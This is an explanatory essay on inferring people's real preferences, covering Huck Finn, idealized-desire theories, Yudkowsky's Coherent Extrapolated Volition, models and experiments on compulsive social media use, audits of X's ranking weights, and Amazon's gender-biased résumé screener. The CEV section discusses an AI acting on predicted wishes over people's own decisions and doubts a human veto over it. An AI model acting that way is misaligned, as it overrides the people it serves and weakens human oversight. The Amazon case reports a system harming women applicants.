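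People don't always deserve credit for lapsing from bad principles. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, recorded attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he put down to fatigue and overcame fairly easily. Arpaly supposes that one evening he is too tired to resist his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, he deserves very little praise, because his concern is so shallow that he acts on it only when exhausted. She judges the depth of a concern partly by how much it takes to stop someone from acting on it. This is a good reason to infer what people care about more from what they keep doing when it is difficult than from what they do once.

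Sliwa (2015), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, disagrees with Arpaly about how much credit Huck deserves. She argues that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right, so Huck's act would have none unless he somehow knew it was right, which he sincerely denies. But Sliwa also describes his moral convictions as false, and nobody in this debate thinks he should have followed them.

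Huck is an awkward case for anyone who wants to use Frankfurt's or Watson's test to decide which desires to act on. He wishes he had the strength to turn Jim in, and if someone asked him in a calm moment what he stood for, he would defend the owner's property rights. By both tests he is like the unwilling addict, with friendship in place of the craving. Frankfurt could accept this, since he never claimed that endorsed desires are good ones. A designer who has a system act on people's stated ideals can't accept it so easily. Giving Huck more time to think wouldn't help either, because he already deliberates hard and deliberating makes him worse.

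Conduct doesn't necessarily show who a person really is. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves altogether. The unwilling addict also acts against his principles, and nobody takes his drug use as a sign of hidden wisdom. If Arpaly is right, he differs from Huck in what his desire responds to. The addict's craving has a physical cause and would continue whatever he learned about the drug, while Huck's reluctance depends on what he has noticed about Jim. Applying this test requires knowing why a person acted, which a log of behavior rarely shows.

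Arpaly still thinks good deliberation matters. For example, it is very hard to vote well without it. She also observes that people who can't tell their virtues from their vices are likely to try to make themselves worse. If Huck had found someone to help him with his self-control, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

### What a fully informed person would want

We might hope that Huck would drop his principles if he knew more and reasoned better. Several philosophers have defined a person's good, or her reasons for acting, by what she would want under those conditions. The ideal preferences on Gabriel's list are of this kind. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind.

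In the 1980s Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. This is an improvement, because somebody who knew everything would have no use for a dictionary, but her actual self might well need one. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in the 1990s and made the same point with Watson's squash player. A perfectly rational loser would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual loser is so angry that he might hit the winner if he got near him, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Smith also thought fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any situation.

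David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could have all the information these theories require. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Nobody can know how it feels to live in an isolated religious community, unaware of any alternative, while also remembering the alternatives. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would have to recall them all at the end, and her comparison would reflect the person she had become by then. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that so much information might change a person's character completely. It is then unclear why the actual person should care what this changed version of her wants for her.

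These objections are much weaker against modest corrections, such as telling an employee about her employer's match. Huck's case is harder because he already knows most of the ordinary facts about Jim, so it isn't obvious what else he should be told. Whoever tells him that slavery is wrong must already know it, and so can't be learning it by asking what an idealized Huck would want. If he is given only facts and logic, he may change his mind, but the theory doesn't guarantee that he will.

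### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted a machine to do this kind of idealization. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a future AI far more capable than people should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. So far this is an ordinary factual error, the kind Bernheim and Rangel would also correct.

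Under the full proposal, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would base these predictions on detailed models of their minds rather than on polls, and would then act where the predicted wishes agree.

Yudkowsky describes three reasons an AI might not be able to rely on a prediction of what someone would want. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. *Spread* is how uncertain or random the prediction is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. All three should reduce the AI's power to act, and its power to bring things about should shrink faster than its power to prevent them. For example, if people's remote and incomprehensible future selves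 would probably prize cheesecake, that is a poor reason to press cheesecake on anyone today, but it may be a good reason to stop somebody from destroying the existing supply. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky is much stricter about human helpers. He thinks they should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. His case for exempting the AI from this rule depends on it predicting far better than a person could and having none of a person's motives for meddling. People couldn't easily check the more distant predictions, since those are by definition the ones they would not readily accept. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and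 either approve or stop it. But he points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future.

The clause about the people we wish we were raises the problem of Huck again. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a good reason to kill. The AI predicts that, with less hatred, Fred would be horrified at the idea, so it leaves the murder out of his volition. That seems right. But Huck regards his sympathy for Jim much as Fred regards hatred, as something that gets in the way of doing right. The same correction would therefore remove Huck's sympathy and leave the principle that he should turn Jim in.

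Yudkowsky could answer that a Huck who knew more and thought faster would no longer wish to be the sort of boy who turns Jim in. He may be right, but then the result depends on the order of the steps. Yudkowsky has the AI ask whether a person wants a desire to count before it asks what his extrapolated volition wants. If the AI put that first question to Huck as he is on the raft, he would exclude his sympathy for Jim. The result also depends on whom Huck grows up with. He could learn many true things from more years among slaveholders or from more years with Jim, but end up with different values in each case.

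LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky had partly provided for this, since an AI that acts only on agreement will do little where people's predicted wishes conflict. Within days, he had second thoughts about his rules for measuring agreement, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

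Requiring agreement doesn't resolve a conflict between methods of extrapolation. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different "attractors", end points that each look best by their own standard, and he is content with any of them that is a good place to live. But two methods could each predict that humanity would overwhelmingly agree, and differ on what it would agree to, so the programmers would have decided between them when they chose where to start.

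## A model of a platform that mistakes engagement for benefit

Yudkowsky's AI would work from detailed models of people's minds. A social media platform has much less information, mostly records of what people open and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform that sincerely tries to help its users has to rely on such records.

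They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips. But he may also have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach, in which case the host's kindness makes things worse. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without this worry.

The model leaves out the platform's profits, just as the host has no financial interest in the chips. Kleinberg and colleagues want to show that misreading behavior can do harm even without a profit motive. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder someone's feed for her own good would have the same problem if he had only her clicks to learn from. People who blame advertising revenue for what is wrong with social media may still be right.

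### How the model works

A user looks at items one after another. With some probability, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and allows for the time she is likely to lose to impulse once she is there. Kleinberg and colleagues call the two selves System 1 and System 2, but their results don't depend on the psychological theory behind those names. The model has four quantities:

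- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from the next.
- *p* is the chance, after each item, that impulse keeps her there. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

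A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still gaining something. It ends after each item with probability 1 − *q*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W* more to her than the alternative. In the second phase she has had enough, but stays for as long as impulse holds her. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gains nothing from them and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

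expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit at all, and both figures are zero.

Take *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. Without any impulse (*p* = 0), she looks at 5 items on average and gains 2.5. If the platform switches to more compulsive content with *p* = 0.5, she looks at 6 items and gains 1.5. When *p* is about 0.714, she looks at 7.5 items and gains nothing. If *p* rises further, she quits.

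A platform that treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users would see steady success followed by a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. They think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

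### Why session data can't separate the cases

The platform in the model observes how long people stay, but not *v*, *q* or *p*. Here are four changes it might make to the content in the example, keeping *W* at 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More compulsive | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
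| More compulsive, but also better | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Padded | 1.3 | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |

All four changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 6, but two of them help the user and two harm her. An experiment that compared session lengths under the old and new content would give the same result for all four, however large the experiment was.

The fourth row illustrates that an appeal to impulse need not be harmful, since content that is hard to put down may also be more worthwhile. But the platform can take that appeal too far. Suppose that *v* keeps rising by 0.8 for each unit of *p*, as it does between the starting point and that row. The benefit then peaks at 3.5, when *p* is 0.5. If the platform keeps raising *p* to lengthen sessions, they reach almost 11 items at *p* of about 0.86, where the benefit is zero again.

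In the last row, the user stays longer because it takes her longer to get what she came for, not because of impulse. This happens when a series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content available is not the most beneficial, it must either be more compulsive or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. So engagement is a good guide to benefit when none of the content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. These conditions may hold for a library of recipes, but they seem less likely to hold for a feed that mixes friends' news, celebrity gossip and political arguments.

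Courts now face the same difficulty. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that addictive features are hard to distinguish from merely engaging ones because both increase the time people spend on a service. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there.

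A platform needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small number of users and checking whether satisfaction rises with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and compulsive. The platform could also insert suggested breaks, which give the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people leave at a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Or it could turn on autoplay and see which videos' viewing increases most. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more compulsive. All of these tests rely on an assumption about how the survey, break or autoplay affects people, and the platform can't get that assumption from the behavioral data alone.

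### Whether the reflective self is the true one

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. They adopt this perspective without arguing for it, but the result depends on it. In the model, the impulsive self enjoys the items that hold her attention, but this enjoyment doesn't count toward the benefit. Suppose it did, and each item in the second phase gave pleasure worth *g*. The second term of the formula would become + *p*(*g* − *W*)/(1 − *p*). If *g* were 1.2 in the example, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 would increase the benefit from 2.5 to 2.7, and the platform would be right to encourage more scrolling.

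Someone who spends an extra half hour on silly videos and calls it a waste may be right, or she may underrate rest because she thinks she ought to be working. Huckleberry Finn's reflective self was certainly the worse guide. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which proposes a recommender that favors enriching items over tempting ones, argues that this isn't paternalism, because any system has to choose which of a user's selves to serve. It also argues that users who could choose between the two kinds of recommender at sign-up would always pick the enriching one. But the paper assumes that the reflective self makes that choice, so the result can't show that the reflective self should take priority. Offering the choice is still a good idea, since it leaves the decision to the user instead of the designer.

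### How much social media use people would rather avoid

The model doesn't measure how strong impulse is on any real service. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated something close to this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

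One was a bonus that paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to, but 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who is happy with her choices has little reason to pay for a restriction on them, so this willingness to pay is better evidence of a conflict than a complaint in a survey.

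From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. About half of this comes fairly directly from the experiment, since the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The other half comes from an economic model in which using the apps less today weakens the desire to use them later. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The 31% is therefore a long-run prediction and less certain than the 16% they observed.

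The estimate could still be too low. It assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems, although most participants could extend a limit when they reached it, and weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises it. On the other hand, the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect. People also spent about half of the time they saved on other phone apps.

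The extensions make the results harder to interpret. The limits people set would have reduced their original use by an average of 53 minutes a day if nobody had been able to override them. Some participants could extend a limit immediately, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes. A person who sets a limit on Monday, and on Tuesday still wants more time after waiting 20 minutes, has made two fairly deliberate choices that conflict. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, which gives priority to Monday's choice. Bernheim and Rangel doubted that a pattern of choices could justify that priority.

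What people say about their own overuse can also mislead. NDTV reports that in a 2025 study of Instagram users by Anderson and Wood, 18% felt "somewhat addicted" and 5% "substantially" so, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. In a second sample of 824 users, those asked to think of their scrolling as an addiction reported less control over it than those told it was a habit.

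Users also differ widely from the average. In the 2020 experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so the same feed may be salad for one user and chips for another. People who overuse an app may still be better off with it than without it. In the worked example, if 31% of the items in a session came from the second phase, the user would still gain about 0.25 overall.

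The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that the reflective self predicts her losses correctly and quits as soon as they outweigh her gains. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day on average. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay may keep returning to an app that makes her worse off.

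This is a problem for one proposed alternative to engagement. *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), suggests inferring benefit from whether people return to a platform. In its model, each visit makes later ones more likely in two ways. The effect of compulsion fades quickly, while the effect of benefit lasts, so the timing of later visits shows how much of each there was. The method recovered users' preferences in synthetic data, but the model leaves out long-term addiction. If habits can last for weeks, as the bonus results suggest, some of what looks like lasting benefit may be habit.

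### When a user can train the algorithm

So far the user's only defense has been to quit. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), she can also refuse tempting items so that the algorithm stops recommending them. Her reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes only engagement, but it will recommend the better item to a user who would refuse the tempting one.

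One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the algorithm learns from it, she gets nothing the first time and 10 from then on. After five rounds she has 40 either way, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five rounds ahead. In general, her horizon must be longer than

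*r*(b)/(*r*(b) − *r*(a)),

where *r*(b) is the reward from the better item and *r*(a) the reward from the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten rounds ahead. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever the algorithm prefers to show her. The condition applies when enough other users like the tempting item that the algorithm recommends it by default. When her own kind of user is common enough, she can steer the algorithm more easily.

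With an extra signal that takes little effort, she doesn't have to look as far ahead. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, which takes 1 unit of effort to press, and that she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music once she starts. Pressing the button lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing the singer every time. In Shirali's solution she accepts him just under half the time, so the first round brings her about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing. She now needs to look only 3.5 rounds ahead instead of 5.

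Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users have to guess whether a refusal or a click on "not interested" will change anything. In the model, the button works because the algorithm treats a click as evidence of what the user wants. If a platform gave that click little weight compared with an hour of listening, pressing the button would take effort without benefiting the user.

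## Audits of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, later X

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023, gave such clicks a lot of weight. On March 31, 2023, the company published much of the code behind its main feed, along with the weights it assigned to different kinds of reactions. Outsiders could then see how a large platform turns behavior into a ranking. Researchers have also compared the posts that the algorithm selects with what users say they want and value.

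### How an engagement ranker works

When a user opened the For You feed in 2023, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A small model narrowed the pool, and a larger one predicted how likely the user was to react to each remaining post in each of ten ways. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight for that reaction, added up the results for each post and put the posts with the highest totals at the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

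The trade publication Social Media Today lists the positive weights, and the software vendor PostEverywhere gives the negative ones.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Replies | 13.5 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
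| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Asks to see less, mutes or blocks | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

In this invented example, a user follows both a friend who has posted a holiday photo and a politician she can't stand. The model gives her a 30% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For the politician's post, it gives her a 2% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of replying and a 0.3% chance of asking to see less. Ignoring the other reactions, the scores are

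photo = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.285

politician = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 − 0.003 × 74 = 0.463.

The politician's post ranks above the photo, although the user is 15 times as likely to like the photo. The score is the same whether her reply agrees with the post or calls it a disgrace, so the formula treats a written complaint as a reason to show her more posts like it.

The weights in the table multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of replies a post has received, so the table is misleadingly summarized when people say, as they often do, that a reply is worth 27 likes. Rare reactions also need large weights to have any influence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026, reports that a comment in the code gives this as one reason the weights differ.

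### What X has changed, and what outsiders still can't see

In January 2026 X published a new system, built on an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. It still adds up weighted predictions, now about sixty of them. When X published new weights in August, as Li and Gao note, the weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. A bonus of 15 raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who also follow her. Posts from accounts she doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score.

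X keeps changing the weights. Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and that a like now has a weight of 0.708. With the August weights, the photo in the example would score 0.20 and the politician 0.13, so their order would reverse. If the friend also followed the user, the photo would score 0.35. The audits below all use data from 2023 or 2024, and none shows how the new weights have changed people's feeds.

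X now also counts the time a person is likely to spend looking at a post, with a weight of 0.004 per second. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving out pauses during scrolling, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. His essay *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also explains why the code alone reveals little. Twitter stored the weights separately because it changed them often, and it could not release the trained models without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the system to see why it recommended a particular post.

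Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found the same difficulty in the version X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code. At 13 points, the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X had also begun using Grok to annotate and rank posts without publishing its prompts or weights. Researchers still have to look at real people's feeds to learn what the algorithm favors.

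### What users said about the tweets it chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 with 806 American users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each participant, covering the page so that she couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. They then showed her all the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

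The time-ordered tweets were the baseline for measuring *amplification*, which is how much more often an algorithm shows a kind of content than a baseline feed would. Comparing the two feeds accounts for whom a person follows, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either one. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings in the time-ordered feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

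| Participants' ratings | Algorithm's feed compared with time-ordered feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
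| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than with a time-ordered feed. If time spent reveals a preference, users preferred the algorithm. When asked, they rated its selection only slightly higher overall and said they felt a little happier reading it, but they preferred the political tweets it had not chosen. Most of the disagreement between what users said and what they did seems to have been about politics.

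Readers' own politics might affect how hostile a tweet seems to them, but the pattern was similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets. The sample is a bigger worry, because participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey, and all of them had agreed to install the extension. The time-ordered feed contained only posts from accounts that participants followed, while Twitter's algorithm could add strangers' posts, so some of the difference between the feeds may come from those posts rather than from ranking by engagement.

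The answers can hardly be called considered preferences. Participants answered yes, no or indifferent for about twenty tweets in a row. That is more deliberate than pausing over a tweet while scrolling, but some participants may have been tired or bored by the end.

### A feed built from those answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said. They gave each tweet 1 point for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection, and they made readers happier.

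The reduction in hostility came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on her side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards. A feed ranked by stated preference might therefore be calmer for each reader while showing her even less of what her opponents think.

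This result counts somewhat against the suspicion that participants were only giving respectable answers. People who wanted to look open-minded would presumably have asked for more posts from the other side and fewer attacks on it. But the result is weak evidence of what participants would choose with more options, because each judged only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of those for engagement. A participant may have welcomed civil posts from opponents but found none in that small set, whereas a platform could search through thousands of posts.

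Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side than the other two feeds did. The designers' values affect only the order of tweets to which the reader gave the same answer, so the method never ranks a tweet she rejected above one she wanted. This seems a modest intervention, though with only three possible answers there are many ties to break.

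The evidence is mildly reassuring for any platform worried that calmer feeds would lose it money. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce people's likes and shares. They also cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back.

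### Stated values and the algorithm's choices

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and compared them with what the users said they valued in life, without reference to any post. They used a standard list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, and had a language model identify which ones each post expressed.

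The researchers compared each user's ranking of the values with how common each value was in posts from accounts the user followed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their values. The researchers then examined which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote to the For You feed. The average correlation between users' values and the values it amplified was −0.150. All of these posts came from accounts the user followed, so posts from strangers cannot explain the result.

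Posts about obeying rules, security and tradition gained the most, while posts about caring for others and protecting nature lost. The conflict was larger for Democrats, at −0.229, than for Republicans, at −0.041. A replication found a similar figure for Democrats, −0.199, but a slightly positive one for Republicans, 0.037. The conflict with Democrats' values is therefore fairly well supported, but the two figures for Republicans are close to zero and have opposite signs.

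Users did not notice how large the mismatch was. Members of both parties thought, on average, that the algorithm amplified values slightly in line with their own. If asked whether the feed reflected their values, they would have given a reassuring but mostly wrong answer.

People may want to read tweets that conflict with their values. A user who ranks caring above security may still want to know about a burglary on her street, and she may follow politicians she opposes to monitor them. Milli and colleagues asked a more relevant question, whether people wanted to see such tweets. The two studies are most convincing together, since they used different measures and both found that the algorithm departed from what many users said.

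### Why replies may be the problem

The mismatch is mostly absent from users' behavior, although it should appear there if the algorithm learns from what people do. Epstein and colleagues recorded participants' reactions for 24 hours and found that the posts they liked and reposted matched their values quite well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with users' values (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans).

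The researchers suggest that people often reply to posts they oppose, and that X gave replies so much weight that it showed these users more such posts, which would then provoke more replies. Democrats would suffer more from this loop because posts expressing Republican values attracted most of the engagement on X, giving Democrats more to argue with. This can happen without any loss of self-control. A user might write a careful reply to a post she thinks is wrong and be glad she did, but still not want to see more posts like it.

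Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions but could still have had a large influence on the ranking. If the predictions matched those frequencies, replies would contribute 0.068 × 13.5, or about 0.92 points per reaction on average, under the 2023 weights. Likes and reposts together would contribute between 0.47 and 0.93, depending on the mix. A reply weight of 5.0 would reduce the contribution from replies by nearly two thirds.

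The direct evidence about replies is thin, since it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, which at 6.8% would include only about 65 replies. Republicans' replies agreed slightly with their values while the algorithm's choices for them did not, so replies can't easily explain the main result for Republicans. The algorithm may have been learning from what was popular across X, and missing parts of the published code make other causes hard to rule out. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens with the claim that the algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. Epstein and colleagues are more careful and say that the explanation still needs a causal test. X could run one by randomly giving some users a lower reply weight and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

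Li and Gao rate replies much more highly. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones, because writing takes effort. In their data on the 2024 election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46.4% for tweets linking to reliable sites that drew the same total engagement. In simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable tweets and sometimes increased it. Holding a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it.

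Both studies could be right, because putting effort into a reply doesn't mean that someone approves of the post. Posts from reliable sources may provoke more discussion, and much of it may be hostile. A platform that promoted only posts it predicted would get replies might therefore show people more news from reliable sources and also more posts they object to. It would do better to also consider the content of the replies.

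### Whether the effects last

Participants in Milli and colleagues' study thought a little worse of their political opponents immediately after reading the tweets the algorithm selected. Longer experiments have not found that this hostility builds up. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 American election. This changed what they saw but had no significant effect on how they felt about the other party.

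*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a later experiment that did find political effects. The researchers randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm increased engagement but did not significantly change hostility between the parties. It shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction among users who were moved to it from the time-ordered feed, but switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions.

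One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This makes the earlier result less reassuring, because Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it, so any lasting influence on whom they followed or what they believed would have remained. But the results may differ only because one experiment studied Facebook in 2020 and the other studied X in 2023.

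If past recommendations influence whom people follow, the algorithm has also partly shaped the chronological feed. Audits that compare that feed with the ranked one will then understate how much the algorithm has changed what people see.

### How ranking changes what people post

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else kept posting as before. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that this design misses a second effect. People who post learn which messages spread and write more of them, which changes what is available to everyone. Even a user with a time-ordered feed then reads posts that other people wrote to rank well. Both groups in an experiment read such posts, so comparing the groups can't measure this effect, however large it is. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking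 for whole communities whose members mostly read one another.

People try to write for the algorithm. After going through the weights, Social Media Today advised its readers to post videos that prompt replies. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post labeled for reply bait do not count toward that post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, because one of the settings is missing from the public code.

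People would also change how they write for a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. Milli and colleagues' simulation could not capture this because it used tweets that had already been written. Some users might have become more civil once readers could mark them down for rudeness, while others might have written more attacks on the other side after noticing that the new ranking barely reduced such attacks.

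## Hiring tools and Facebook's News Feed: systems that learn prejudice people disavow

Job applicants rarely see how software has ranked them, whereas users of X can see the posts that the algorithm picked for them. Hiring software also learns from other people's behavior rather than the applicants' own. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated résumés from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project.

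### What Amazon's tool learned

The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men. The models recognized about 50,000 terms and gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

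Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the explicit terms, but this couldn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. A program that ignores the word "women's" can still score verbs, hobbies and colleges, which together may indicate an applicant's sex quite well. Many of these details also help predict ability, so the engineers couldn't just delete them all.

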